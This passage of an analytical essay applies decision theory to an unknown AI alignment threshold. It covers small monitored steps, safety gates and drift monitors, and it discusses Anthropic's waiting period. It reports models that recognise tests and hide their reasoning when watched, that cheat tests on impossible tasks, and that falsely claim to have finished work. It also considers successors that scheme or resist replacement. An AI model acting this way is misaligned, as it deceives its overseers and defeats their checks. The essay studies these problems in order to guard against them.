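This problem affects more than maximin. Denoeux's review, *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), cites a result by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz. Under four axioms and some technical assumptions, a rule for decisions under ignorance can depend only on each option's best and worst outcomes. In the table, proceeding at 0.70 has a best outcome of 0 and a worst of 100, while raising alignment has 10 and 110. Raising alignment is worse on both, so such a rule never favours it over proceeding. A pessimist would halt, and an optimist would proceed at once.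 Extra alignment short of the maximum is worthwhile only if the threshold is somewhere in the middle, and developers can't account for that possibility without some idea of how likely it is.

The choice also depends on the size of the losses. If a failed process loses more than 130 instead of 100, developers who follow minimax regret also halt. If it loses more than 180, those who give the cases equal weight halt too. Many people would say that an AI catastrophe is far more than twice as bad as a halt. For them, all three rules recommend halting as long as 0.99 is on the list, and raising alignment once it is removed.

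### How to count the cases

Equal weighting gives an answer that depends on how finely people divide the cases, even though it seems the most natural way to express ignorance. Suppose developers replace the single threshold of 0.99 with four, at 0.93, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99. A system at 0.90 fails in all four, so each case has the same losses as the original one. The list now has six cases, and the average loss from raising alignment goes from 43.3 to 76.7. Developers who follow equal weighting would now halt, although they have learned nothing about AI.

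Denoeux's review illustrates the same problem with an investor who splits one case in two, according to whether there is life on Mars. The investments pay the same either way, but equal weighting recommends a different investment when the investor learns there is no life on Mars.

Critics often treat this as a reason to drop equal weighting, but its rivals have problems of their own. Mathematicians have tested such rules against axioms since at least Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*. The philosopher Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proved that no rule can meet all five of these conditions:

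- Splitting a case into two identical ones never changes the ranking of options.
- Adding an option never changes how people rank the others.
- If two options differ only in which of two cases brings which outcome, and neither case is more probable, they rank equally.
- An option that is never worse and sometimes better ranks higher.
- If one option ranks at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, then the first ranks at least as high as the third.

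Gustafsson thinks the other four conditions are more plausible than the one about splitting. He concludes that every plausible rule depends on how people divide up the cases, so this dependence is not an objection to equal weighting in particular.

Maximin doesn't depend on how people split the cases, but it violates the dominance condition. Suppose developers could raise their system from 0.70 to 0.90 without giving anything up. If 0.99 is on the list of possible thresholds, both systems have a worst loss of 100, so maximin gives no reason to prefer the better one, even though that is the one choice developers can make without an estimate.

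Minimax regret violates the condition on adding options. Suppose someone proposes a fourth plan, a research programme that loses 20 if the threshold is 0.99 and 100 otherwise. Its largest regret is 100, so developers who follow the rule would not choose it. But it lowers the smallest possible loss if the threshold is 0.99, which increases the regret of raising alignment in that case from 40 to 90. The largest regret of halting is still 70, so adding the programme makes these developers switch from raising alignment to halting.

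Under minimax regret, adding a new option can change how the existing ones rank. Manski defends the rule in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), citing the economist Amartya Sen's argument that obeying an axiom that forbids this is not in itself a sound basis for judging a rule. He adds that when minimax regret selects a single option, no other option dominates it. This is a reasonable defence for a doctor with a short, settled list of treatments. But alignment researchers keep proposing new plans, and it would be strange if each proposal could change whether the existing ones were safe enough.

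Gustafsson suggests a non-arbitrary way to divide cases, counting two as different only if some possible option would turn out differently in them. For alignment, this makes every threshold a separate case. A threshold of 0.93 differs from one of 0.95, for example, because a system at 0.94 would succeed under the first and fail under the second. Gustafsson expects his suggestion to multiply the number of cases enormously, and here it gives infinitely many.

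Developers with no estimate of the threshold have to spread their probability over a continuous scale, and the result depends on which scale they use. Under a uniform prior on the threshold from 0 to 1, a system at 0.90 has a 10% risk of failure. But they could equally well use the shortfall from 1 that the process tolerates, which might be a tenth, a hundredth or a thousandth. If they give each tenfold range between 0.001 and 1 the same probability, the same system has a 67% risk. Both priors treat all cases alike, and developers who know nothing about the threshold have no reason to choose one over the other.

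### Info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed *info-gap theory* for cases where people don't know how wrong their best guess might be. As Ben-Haim (2010) describes it, people start from their best guess and widen the range around it until the range includes a value that would make their plan unacceptable. The widest range a plan can tolerate is its robustness, and they prefer the most robust plan. The method uses neither probabilities nor a fixed list of cases.

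In alignment, if the best guess at the threshold is 0.60 and a system is at 0.75, its robustness is 0.15. This is the usual safety margin, calculated with a guess in place of the threshold.

On a single scale, the more aligned of two systems is always more robust, whatever the guess, but dominance already settles that when the costs are equal. The guess affects the ranking once alignment has more than one dimension. Suppose system A scores 0.90 on honesty and 0.70 on care, and system B scores 0.75 and 0.80. If the best guess is that successors need 0.60 on both, A's smaller margin is 0.10 and B's is 0.15, so B is more robust. If the best guess is 0.70 for honesty and 0.50 for care, A's smaller margin is 0.20 and B's is 0.05, so A is. (These numbers are invented.)

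Ben-Haim accepts that a different guess will usually lead to a different decision. He replies that people use the theory to ask how wrong the guess can be, so they don't assume it is correct. He leaves the question of how much robustness is enough to people's value judgement, so developers deciding when to stop still have to answer it themselves.

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher and longtime critic of info-gap theory, objects in *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012) that the theory measures how well a plan copes with small errors around an estimate, in situations where the estimate is poor and the range of possibilities is vast. In *Review 2-2022* (2022), he adds that if the estimate may be a wild guess, there is no reason to think the truth lies near it. The theory's search also stops at the first value that makes a plan fail, so it shows nothing about how the plan would do beyond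 that point.

For example, suppose that under plan X, developers start with a system at 0.75 and have no checks, so the plan fails if the threshold is above 0.75. Under plan Y, they start at 0.70 and go back if successors get worse. Alignment drifts most slowly near the threshold, so people might miss the decline if the threshold is between 0.70 and 0.75, but notice it in time if the threshold is higher. If the best guess for the threshold is 0.60, X has a robustness of 0.15 and Y only 0.10, so a developer who follows info-gap theory prefers X. But X fails for thresholds across a quarter of the scale, and Y across only a twentieth.

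Ben-Haim replies that the analysis isn't local because the range around the guess usually grows without limit, and that people often can't use maximin because they don't know the worst case. That may be true of a flood or a financial crisis. But he also notes that the range is limited when the quantity is limited by definition, and the alignment scale ends at 1. Developers can therefore examine every possible threshold, so Sniedovich's criticism is especially strong for alignment.

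The two also disagree about whether info-gap theory is new. In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, Sniedovich argues that the theory's robustness model is a simple version of maximin. Ben-Haim accepts that one can always describe info-gap choices in maximin terms by assuming suitable beliefs about how large the uncertainty is. But he says that people who already hold such beliefs may choose differently under the two rules. The difference is small for developers, because they need a worst case to use maximin and a best guess to use info-gap theory, and both are claims about where the threshold might be.

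### Bounds on the threshold

Developers with no estimate of the threshold can sometimes still rule out part of the scale. If a system repeatedly builds successors that are clearly less aligned than it is, the threshold must be higher than that system's alignment. If the system scored 0.70 on a test that can be wrong by up to 0.05, developers can conclude that the threshold is above 0.65.

A lower bound on the threshold can settle some choices without probabilities. Suppose developers have shown that the threshold is above 0.70, which removes the 0.50 case from the table. Proceeding at 0.70 then loses 100 in both remaining cases, while halting loses 70, so halting dominates proceeding. But the bound doesn't settle whether to halt or raise alignment to 0.90, because that depends on whether the threshold is above 0.90.

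If a basin of attraction exists, full alignment is an upper bound on the threshold, but that is of little use to developers who can't reach it. If they could show that the threshold was at most 0.90, raising alignment would lose 10 in both remaining cases, compared with 70 for halting, so they would have no reason to halt. With both a lower and an upper bound, raising alignment would be the best choice whatever probabilities they assigned, and they wouldn't need to know whether the threshold was 0.75 or 0.85.

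Lowering the upper bound on the threshold would require a system that had built many generations of successors without human help and stayed aligned. No such system exists, though some experiments come a little closer than others. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes how Claude Sonnet 5 was used to repair an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This version had received some alignment-related training but not most of what Anthropic gives its released models. The agent had to address ten known failures together, and the researchers rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the repaired model's alignment scores came close to those of the released Opus 4.8.

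If one step like this represented the whole process, it would suggest that Sonnet 5 was already above the threshold. But people chose the failures and set the rule for rejecting bad methods. It was also only one step, and if the threshold rises, alignment can improve for several generations before declining. The result is therefore evidence that an AI can improve a slightly stronger one under supervision, but it gives no upper bound on the threshold for an unsupervised process.

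Lower bounds have problems too, because whether a flaw grows may depend on what kind it is. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave open models with up to 70 billion parameters one of several flaws, then tried seven methods that encourage a model to agree with itself, most of which train it on its own outputs. The training usually reduced reward hacking, including in about 80% of runs for two of the methods. But sycophancy usually got worse under all seven, and fell in only 12% to 42% of runs. Africa and Mani suggest that such training tends to remove unstable flaws and reinforce stable ones.

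They also show mathematically that generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score makes a flaw more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of a model's answers are sycophantic and the method keeps the highest-scoring of three. If sycophantic answers always score highest, it keeps one 66% of the time, and if they always score lowest, under 3%. In the experiments, however, selection seemed to matter less than the effect of training on the model's own answers.

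This was one round of training rather than a series of successors, so it is only a loose analogy. But it suggests that a single number for starting alignment may not determine what happens next. If a system at 0.80 fails because it is sycophantic, an equally aligned system with a different flaw might succeed, so 0.80 would not be a lower bound on the threshold for both.

Researchers might try to combine bounds from several experiments. Manski shows how this works for patients of three clinicians, where the data place the survival rates between 0.4 and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, and 0.5 and 1. If the true rate is the same for all three groups, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6. That range is much narrower than any one clinician's data give, but it depends entirely on the assumption of equal rates. Combining alignment results from different companies' models would require a similar assumption, that their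 thresholds are the same.

### Is a wide range enough to act on?

Developers could set a margin with only a wide range to go on, as people often do with other decisions. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) describes an attempt to choose a climate policy when experts disagree about which economic model of climate change is right. The researchers built 100 versions of the model from the published literature, derived candidate policies from them, and ranked those policies across possible futures using minimax regret. They didn't need agreed probabilities for the 100 versions, and as the title indicates, the method favoured faster cuts in emissions.

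The climate researchers could take their list of models from a large literature, though, and modest errors in a climate policy usually do modest harm, whereas falling just short of a threshold can lose everything. If developers can choose any level of alignment, not only 0.70 or 0.90, the threshold might lie just above whichever level they choose. A little more effort would then have avoided a loss of 100, so the largest regret is about 100 or more at every level short of full alignment. The largest regret of halting is 70, so developers who follow minimax regret would halt, which differs from the table's answer.

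Manski also shows that when a planner can divide people between two treatments, minimax regret recommends a mixture. With the losses in the table, the formula assigns 60% of developers' effort to raising alignment and proceeding, and 40% to halting. Splitting makes sense for patients, because if one treatment fails, the patients given the other are unharmed, but it makes much less sense if one badly aligned AI could cause a catastrophe for everyone.

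The best argument for acting on a range is that developers may need only rough probabilities, not an exact prior. In the table, raising alignment is better than proceeding at 0.70 if the threshold has more than a 10% chance of lying between 0.70 and 0.90, and better than halting if the threshold has less than a 60% chance of being above 0.90. Someone who thinks these chances are 30% and 20% could be badly wrong about both and still make the right choice. People who disagree about how wide the basin is could also have estimates that meet both conditions.

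How easily a margin can be set without an estimate depends on the loss from failure. If a failed process loses 10,000, raising alignment is better than proceeding at 0.70 as long as the chance of a threshold between 0.70 and 0.90 is more than 0.1%. Almost everyone would accept that the chance is that high, so a wide range is enough to reject a small margin. But raising alignment to 0.90 is better than halting only if the chance of a threshold above 0.90 is less than 0.6%. To justify proceeding, developers would have to show that this chance is below 0.6% rather than, say, 5%, and a wide range isn't precise enough to show that.

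## Can small, monitored steps replace knowledge of the threshold?

Developers who can't tell whether the chance of a threshold above 0.90 is 0.6% or 5% could try to proceed without estimating the threshold. They could build a successor only slightly more capable than the current system, measure whether it is at least as aligned, and continue only if it is. Alignment should rise between generations only inside the basin of attraction, so a rise suggests that the system is above the threshold, wherever the threshold is. If alignment fell, developers would discard the successor. This looks much easier than estimating the threshold, but it relies on developers noticing a fall while they can still undo it.

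### Measuring the direction of change

Comparing two systems has one advantage over measuring a single system. If a test scores every system 0.05 too high, developers can remove the error by subtracting one system's score from the other's.

Random errors remain when developers compare two scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each score has a standard deviation of 0.03. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 0.042, and if alignment hasn't changed, half of the comparisons will still show a fall. Developers who stopped at every measured fall would soon stop for no reason. To keep false alarms to 5%, they would have to ignore measured falls smaller than 0.07.

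In the earlier doubling example, a system that started at 0.69, just below the threshold, lost only 0.01 in the first generation. A drop that small has only an 8% chance of setting off the alarm, barely above the false alarm rate. The drop from one generation to the next doesn't reach 0.07 until the fourth successor. If developers compare every successor with the original system instead, the drop reaches 0.07 at the third. Comparing with the original also helps against slow erosion. If each successor lost 0.02, it would pass most comparisons with its immediate predecessor, but the total loss after ten generations would be 0.20.

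Smaller steps make changes in alignment harder to measure. If capability rises by less in each generation, alignment probably changes by less too, but the test is as noisy as before. Developers need about four times as many test runs to detect a change half the size.

The other difficulty is that a test's bias may differ between the two systems. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell around half the time that it was in a test, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. If a successor recognises more tests than its predecessor, and behaves better when it does, its score can rise while its alignment falls. A comparison that gets the direction of change right can also mislead, as in the earlier example where the requirement rose with each generation and alignment improved three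 times before it fell.

### Why smaller steps don't lower the risk by themselves

If a system needs more alignment as it becomes more capable, there could be a level of capability at which it starts to need more alignment than it has. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this level is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 units of capability. Going straight to 50 units then carries a 50% risk of crossing it.

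Going one unit at a time carries the same risk. The first step has a 1 in 100 chance of crossing the danger point. If nothing happens, 99 units remain, so the second step has a 1 in 99 chance, and so on. The chance of getting through all fifty steps is

99/100 × 98/99 × … × 50/51 = 50/100,

because each denominator cancels the numerator before it. Economists call the risk of the next step, given that nothing has gone wrong so far, the *hazard rate*. Here it rises from 1% at the first step to 2% after fifty. Each step that goes well shows that the levels behind it were safe, but the next step is slightly more dangerous than the last. (If most of the danger lay at low levels, the hazard rate could fall instead.)

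Small steps reduce the risk only if developers gain something useful between them, such as a warning, a chance to go back, or information that changes their next decision. Suppose that whenever they cross the danger point, they have an 80% chance of noticing in time to discard the successor. A 50% risk of catastrophe then falls to 10%. To reduce it to 1%, they would have to notice in time in 98% of cases.

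Step size can affect how well the warning works. If developers jump 50 units and cross the danger point, they end up 25 units past it on average. If they move one unit at a time and check after each step, they are at most one unit past it at the first check after crossing. A system far beyond the danger point may be able to hide its flaws or resist being replaced, while one just beyond it probably can't. This is the best reason to take small steps, but it holds only if the check can detect a problem that has only just begun.

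More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of fifty independent checks has a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Developers who have explained away several false alarms will find it easier to explain away a real one.

On the other hand, if one check misses a crossing, the check at the next step may catch it. If each check had an independent 80% chance of catching a crossing, three checks would miss less than 1% of crossings. But repeating the same test would repeat its blind spots, as with the copied AI reviewers earlier, so developers would have to use different tests at each step. The damage would also have to stay reversible until a check caught the crossing.

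### The economics of unknown tipping points

Environmental economists have worked on this problem for decades. In the mid-1990s, Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel studied groundwater and endangered species, where heavy use may cause irreversible damage once it passes a level nobody knows in advance. Li, Crépin and Lindahl review the later models in *The Economics of Tipping Points*. These models treat an unknown tipping point as a hazard rate and let the planner learn over time.

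If damage follows as soon as someone crosses the tipping point, every level reached without damage is safe to stay at, and only new steps add risk. A step is worth taking if its benefit exceeds its expected loss. Suppose the tipping point is equally likely to be at any of 100 units of capability, crossing it causes a loss of 10,000, and each unit gained is worth 150. The 34th step has a 1 in 67 chance of crossing, for an expected loss of 149, so it is just worth taking. The expected loss from the 35th is more than 150, so the developers stop at 34 units. They have not found the tipping point, and they have run a 34% risk of crossing it.

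If the warning is added and works 80% of the time, and an alarm has no consequence except ending the project, the expected loss from each step falls to a fifth of what it was. Developers who follow the same rule then keep going until 87 units. Their risk of catastrophe is 17%, compared with 7% if they had stopped at 34 units as before. A safety measure makes further steps look worthwhile, and taking those steps offsets part of the reduction in risk.

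In the climate model of *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), a planner learns where a tipping point lies by observing how the climate responds in each period, which is close to the generation-by-generation test. Even though it can learn, this planner is more cautious than one who faces no tipping points. The optimal carbon tax rises more strongly over time, and peak warming is up to 0.5°C lower. An earlier version, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (2012), found that tipping points raise the near-term tax by up to 45%. It also found that a planner who dislikes not knowing the probabilities could in principle choose a higher or a lower tax, but chose a higher one in the numerical model.

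*Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) drops the assumption that damage follows at once. In its model, reaching an untried level may trigger a catastrophe that arrives only after a random delay, so one may already be on its way because of past experiments. A level may seem safe only because it was reached recently. Two companies with equally capable models would then face different risks if one had reached that capability over three years and the other in three months, because the slower company has had longer to see whether its earlier steps triggered a catastrophe.

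*Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes* (2019) finds that the best policy in such a model is rapid experiments followed by cautious phases in which the planner waits to see what happens, rather than a steady pace. The 2026 version adds that experimentation can stop and resume later. As time passes without bad news, the planner grows more confident that the earlier steps did no harm.

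A delay before the loss can also encourage experiments, because planners who discount the future give it less weight. That reasoning is hard to accept for a catastrophe that affects everyone, and a company racing to release its next model might find it attractive for the wrong reasons.

These models treat the signal as honest. A misaligned successor might distort it, and even a well-meaning successor could be hard to assess.

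### How strict the check has to be

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies a system that proposes one change after another to its own parameters. A safety gate accepts or rejects each change. At step *n*, δₙ is the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe change, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) is the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires two things of a good gate:

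- The sum of all the δₙ is finite, so the total risk stays bounded however long the process runs.
- The sum of all the TPRₙ is infinite, so the system never stops improving.

A gate with a constant 1% chance of error fails the first condition, because over enough steps an accident becomes almost certain, so the gate has to get stricter over time. But if safe and unsafe changes look partly alike to the test, a stricter gate also rejects more of the safe ones. Scrivens proves that when the risk per step shrinks in the ways people would normally plan for, the sum of the TPRₙ is finite too, so the system eventually stops improving. Scrivens acknowledges that the proof does not cover risk that shrinks very slowly.

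Over 20 successors, the quality of the test matters much more than the theorem about infinitely many. If the test scores of safe and unsafe successors follow bell curves of equal width, the best possible gate accepts a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ) of the safe ones, where δ is the risk allowed per successor and Δ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If developers want a total risk of 1% over 20 successors, δ is 0.05%. With Δ = 1, the gate then accepts about 1% of safe successors, so developers would reject roughly ninety safe successors for each one they kept. With Δ = 5, it accepts 96%.

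Scrivens reports separations of less than 0.1 in three test systems, which would make this kind of gate nearly useless. In the preprint's finite example, with a million steps and a total risk allowance of 1, a gate accepts at most about 87 improvements. That allowance is generous, since it would permit an average of one unsafe change if every proposal were unsafe.

Scrivens proposes replacing the test with a proof. Suppose developers have a safe system and know how far it is from being unsafe, as well as the maximum rate at which its behaviour can change with its parameters. Dividing the distance by that rate gives a radius within which every change is safe. In a trial on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, this method accepted 35% of safe changes and no unsafe ones, provided that the estimated rate was correct. Without that condition, the result held only for changes to at most 17,408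 parameters, a tiny part of the model.

The distance in this calculation is a safety margin, so developers would have to know how far their system is from the threshold before they could prove that a step was safe. The small steps were supposed to replace that knowledge. Developers would also need a mathematical definition of "safe", which nobody has for alignment. Scrivens is the only author of this preprint, and the inequality is standard, as Scrivens acknowledges. The useful part is the pair of conditions, because a company that plans to let AI improve itself indefinitely can't meet the first with a fixed error rate.

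### What a drift index can detect

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build a monitor for a model that revises its own answers. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, revised its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds. The tasks came in equal numbers from standard tests of coding, truthfulness and mathematics. After each round the monitor calculated a Goal Drift Index, which combines changes in the answers' meaning (38% of the weight), statistical distribution (29%), structure (21%) and vocabulary (12%). Revision stopped if the index rose above 0.44, if the model broke its rules completely, or if earlier gains were likely to be lost.

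Scores rose by 18.3% on coding and 16.8% on mathematics, but by only 3.8% on truthfulness, with 170 rule violations, more than half of them fabrications. The average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three areas. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that preserving alignment during recursive self-improvement is feasible.

That conclusion goes far beyond the experiment. The model revised answers and never trained a successor, so the index measured how much the answers changed. An answer can change a lot by becoming correct, and a model that starts with a bad goal and keeps it shows no drift. The 0.44 limit and the weights came from only 18 tasks over three rounds each. The preprint also reports the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer as both 27.5% and 91.5%, describing each as 173 of 189, which is 91.5%.

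The procedure is still better than most of what a developer might improvise, because it sets the stopping rule in advance and checks after every round. The hard part of applying it to successors is that developers would need to measure goals instead of wording.

### When each generation vouches for the next

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which AI systems help check their successors. People and copies of Agent N research how to align Agent N+1, then estimate the probability that it isn't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. If that probability is high enough, Agent N+1 joins the team that assesses Agent N+2. The plan needs a first agent that isn't scheming, and it relies on the hope that each gap in capability is small enough for the current agent to handle.

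Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan can fail even if every agent is trying to help. The research may contain errors that neither people nor AI notice, so everyone is confident in a successor that isn't aligned. They set aside the possibilities that an agent sabotages the research or that nobody finds a way to align the next agent. In the second case, developers would at least know that they had failed.

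Science usually recovers from such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. The mistake lasted for decades, but nothing terrible followed. If developers are wrong about a successor, they may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake, and then it may be too late for further research to help. Capability research has less of this problem, because developers can quickly learn from a benchmark whether a change worked. Small steps therefore tend to advance capability faster than they improve the checks.

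Today's systems already make errors of the relevant kind. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's that in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished. These errors are fairly easy to catch because people know the tasks are impossible. The paper also gives a subtler example, in which an agent saves an evaluation in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the researchers are looking for. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

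The argument adds a requirement to the generation-by-generation test. If Agent N+1 will help to assess Agent N+2, developers must also judge whether people will be able to check Agent N+1's research. A successor can be as aligned as its predecessor but less suitable for assessing the next agent, because its work is harder to follow.

Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect undetected errors but don't estimate how common they would be. People who work with AI researchers every day may reasonably think they will catch most of these errors for a while, but that period may end without a signal. Suppose that in the earlier example the warning works 99% of the time up to 25 units of capability and 50% of the time from 25 to 50. The total risk is about 13%, and almost all of it comes from the range between 25 and 50. Developers who stopped at 25 units would face a risk of 0.25%. A developer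 with good checks at low capability could therefore decide when to stop without knowing the danger point, but would have to know where the checks start to fail.

According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), Christiano thinks companies' risk assessment is probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong, and their governance is probably not mature enough to respond properly.

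### Anthropic's waiting period

If errors take time to surface, developers could allow more time. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a waiting period and a delay to the training of the company's next model (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the rule is an experiment and that the waiting period may grow longer.

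Amodei wants Congress to require much more. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the period substantially. He compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, he argues that even a short wait stops companies from immediately using a new model to develop the next generation.

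Liski and Salanié's delays offer a way to compare the two lengths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw, and that the flaw, if present, has a 50% chance of appearing in any 30 days. After 14 days with no sign of it, the chance that the model has the flaw is still 7.4%. After 60 days it is 2.7%, and after 90 days it is 1.4%. On these assumptions, a 14-day wait provides little evidence, and most of the benefit comes in the following weeks.

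The assumptions are generous, because some flaws may appear only when the model does research on its successors, which the rule forbids. The rule exempts safety research, and people could learn something by watching the model do it. But the exemption also lets a new model immediately help with the evidence about whether later models are safe, where Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to go uncaught. Developers who share this worry might prefer to also delay at least the safety work that informs decisions about successors.

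Critics have focused on how short a delay the rule would produce. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delay is short because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project is more positive. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and waits of 14 days by about two weeks. He calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and useful practice, but wants a longer one.

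Both estimates come from the same group's modelling, so they don't confirm each other, and Lifland says his have wide uncertainty. They also estimate only how much the rule would delay superintelligence. Generation-by-generation testing depends on whether people have a test that would find a flaw and use the 14 days to run it, so a rule that hardly delayed superintelligence could still be valuable, and a long delay without such a test could be worth little.

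The proposal's wording leaves another gap. The legal waiting period would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its models in many small steps might never trigger it. Lifland's estimate assumes that every incremental improvement would count, an assumption he calls generous. A law could close the gap by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period. A fixed reference like this also helps to catch slow erosion.

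A wait also ends on a set date, whatever people have learned by then, unless someone extends it. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei has also suggested checkpoints, where a model that reaches a certain capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before advancing. Checkpoints would make the rule depend more on evidence and less on a date, but somebody has to judge the evidence. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, objects that the regulator becomes a single point of failure, and that such rules favour large companies that can afford the lawyers (Freedom Bunker). His first objection applies to any check with one decision-maker, including a company's own safety team.

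Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, rejects the approach. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, so six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. His figure is higher than Gould and Bostock's 37 days because he assumes that no progress happens during the waits. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who has no idea where the edge is and proposes to slow down from 90 km/h, when the only safe course is to stop.

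Slowing down helps a driver who can see a cliff edge a few metres ahead, because a slower car needs less room to brake. If fog hides the edge completely, slowing down only delays the fall. Amodei's waits are therefore worth having only if the tests Anthropic runs during them can detect a badly aligned model before it helps to build the next one, and the company has not shown that they can.

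## When does an unknown threshold justify a halt?

Häggström's driver loses very little by stopping, but a halt in AI development would delay whatever good AI might do, and a company that halted alone would lose ground to its rivals. Environmental policymakers have argued for decades about whether uncertainty about a danger is reason enough to accept losses like these, mostly under the heading of the *precautionary principle*.

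### The precautionary principle

Governments adopted a weak form of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, at a United Nations conference on the environment. They agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This version removes an excuse for doing nothing but doesn't oblige anyone to act, so most AI developers could accept it.

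The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on those who propose an activity. The Wingspread Statement, written by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists in 1998, took this position and called for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment. Under this rule, developers would halt until they had shown that their system was above the alignment threshold. Nobody knows how to show that, so the halt would be indefinite.

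The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including the precaution itself. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market until its safety is certain protects some patients from side effects, but patients the drug would have saved die. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Similarly, a halt in AI development might delay cures. Sunstein argues that people think the principle gives them guidance only because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

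Sunstein's objection shows that people have to compare the risks on each side, not that those risks are equal. He accepts a narrower rule for catastrophic dangers that people can't assign meaningful probabilities to, as long as they also count the cost of the precaution and any catastrophe it might cause.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to work out when such a rule is reasonable. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) he defends maximin, the worst-case rule, but only under four conditions. He took the first three from the philosopher John Rawls:

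- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the worst outcome of the safest option.
- The other options have outcomes they could not accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

In the earlier table of invented losses, halting lost 70, a failed process lost 100 and a successful one could lose nothing. Maximin recommended a halt, but Gardiner's second condition is not met, because developers would give up a possible gain of 70 to avoid an extra loss of 30. If a failed process loses 10,000, the possible gain of 70 looks small and the condition is much easier to meet. Someone who expects AI to end most diseases would reply that a halt loses far more than 70.

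The fourth condition is easier to settle. Developers who can't assign a probability to a threshold above 0.90 can still agree that such a threshold is realistic, since people routinely guard against much less likely dangers.

A halt can also be temporary, which makes the comparison more favourable to halting. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that failure causes a loss of 10,000 and each month of halting causes a loss of 5. Another month is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of failure by more than 0.05 percentage points. That is a low bar if researchers are finding and fixing flaws, but a month in which nobody learns or improves anything adds a loss of 5 and leaves the risk unchanged. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore justifies a halt only if there is also some reason to think that the time will help.

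### For and against stopping

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international ban. They would limit unmonitored computing power to around eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. Their case doesn't depend on ignorance of the threshold, because they are confident that current methods can't reach it. Häggström reaches a similar conclusion from ignorance alone, which is a weaker premise, but his argument is also easier to answer with new evidence.

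Christiano wants to slow AI development now, until companies and governments have the security, governance and risk management to stop when necessary. He accepts that developers may also have to stop on the present path. In the lectures he and Wiblin published, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He calls any such figure a subjective opinion, since nobody has a quantitative model or a set of comparable cases.

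Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he says, it would stop. Under the strong precautionary principle, developers halt until they have shown that their system is safe. Amodei's rule reverses this burden of proof, since developers continue until they conclude that safe AI is impossible. If the evidence stays as unclear as it is now, development would remain halted under the principle but continue indefinitely under his rule.

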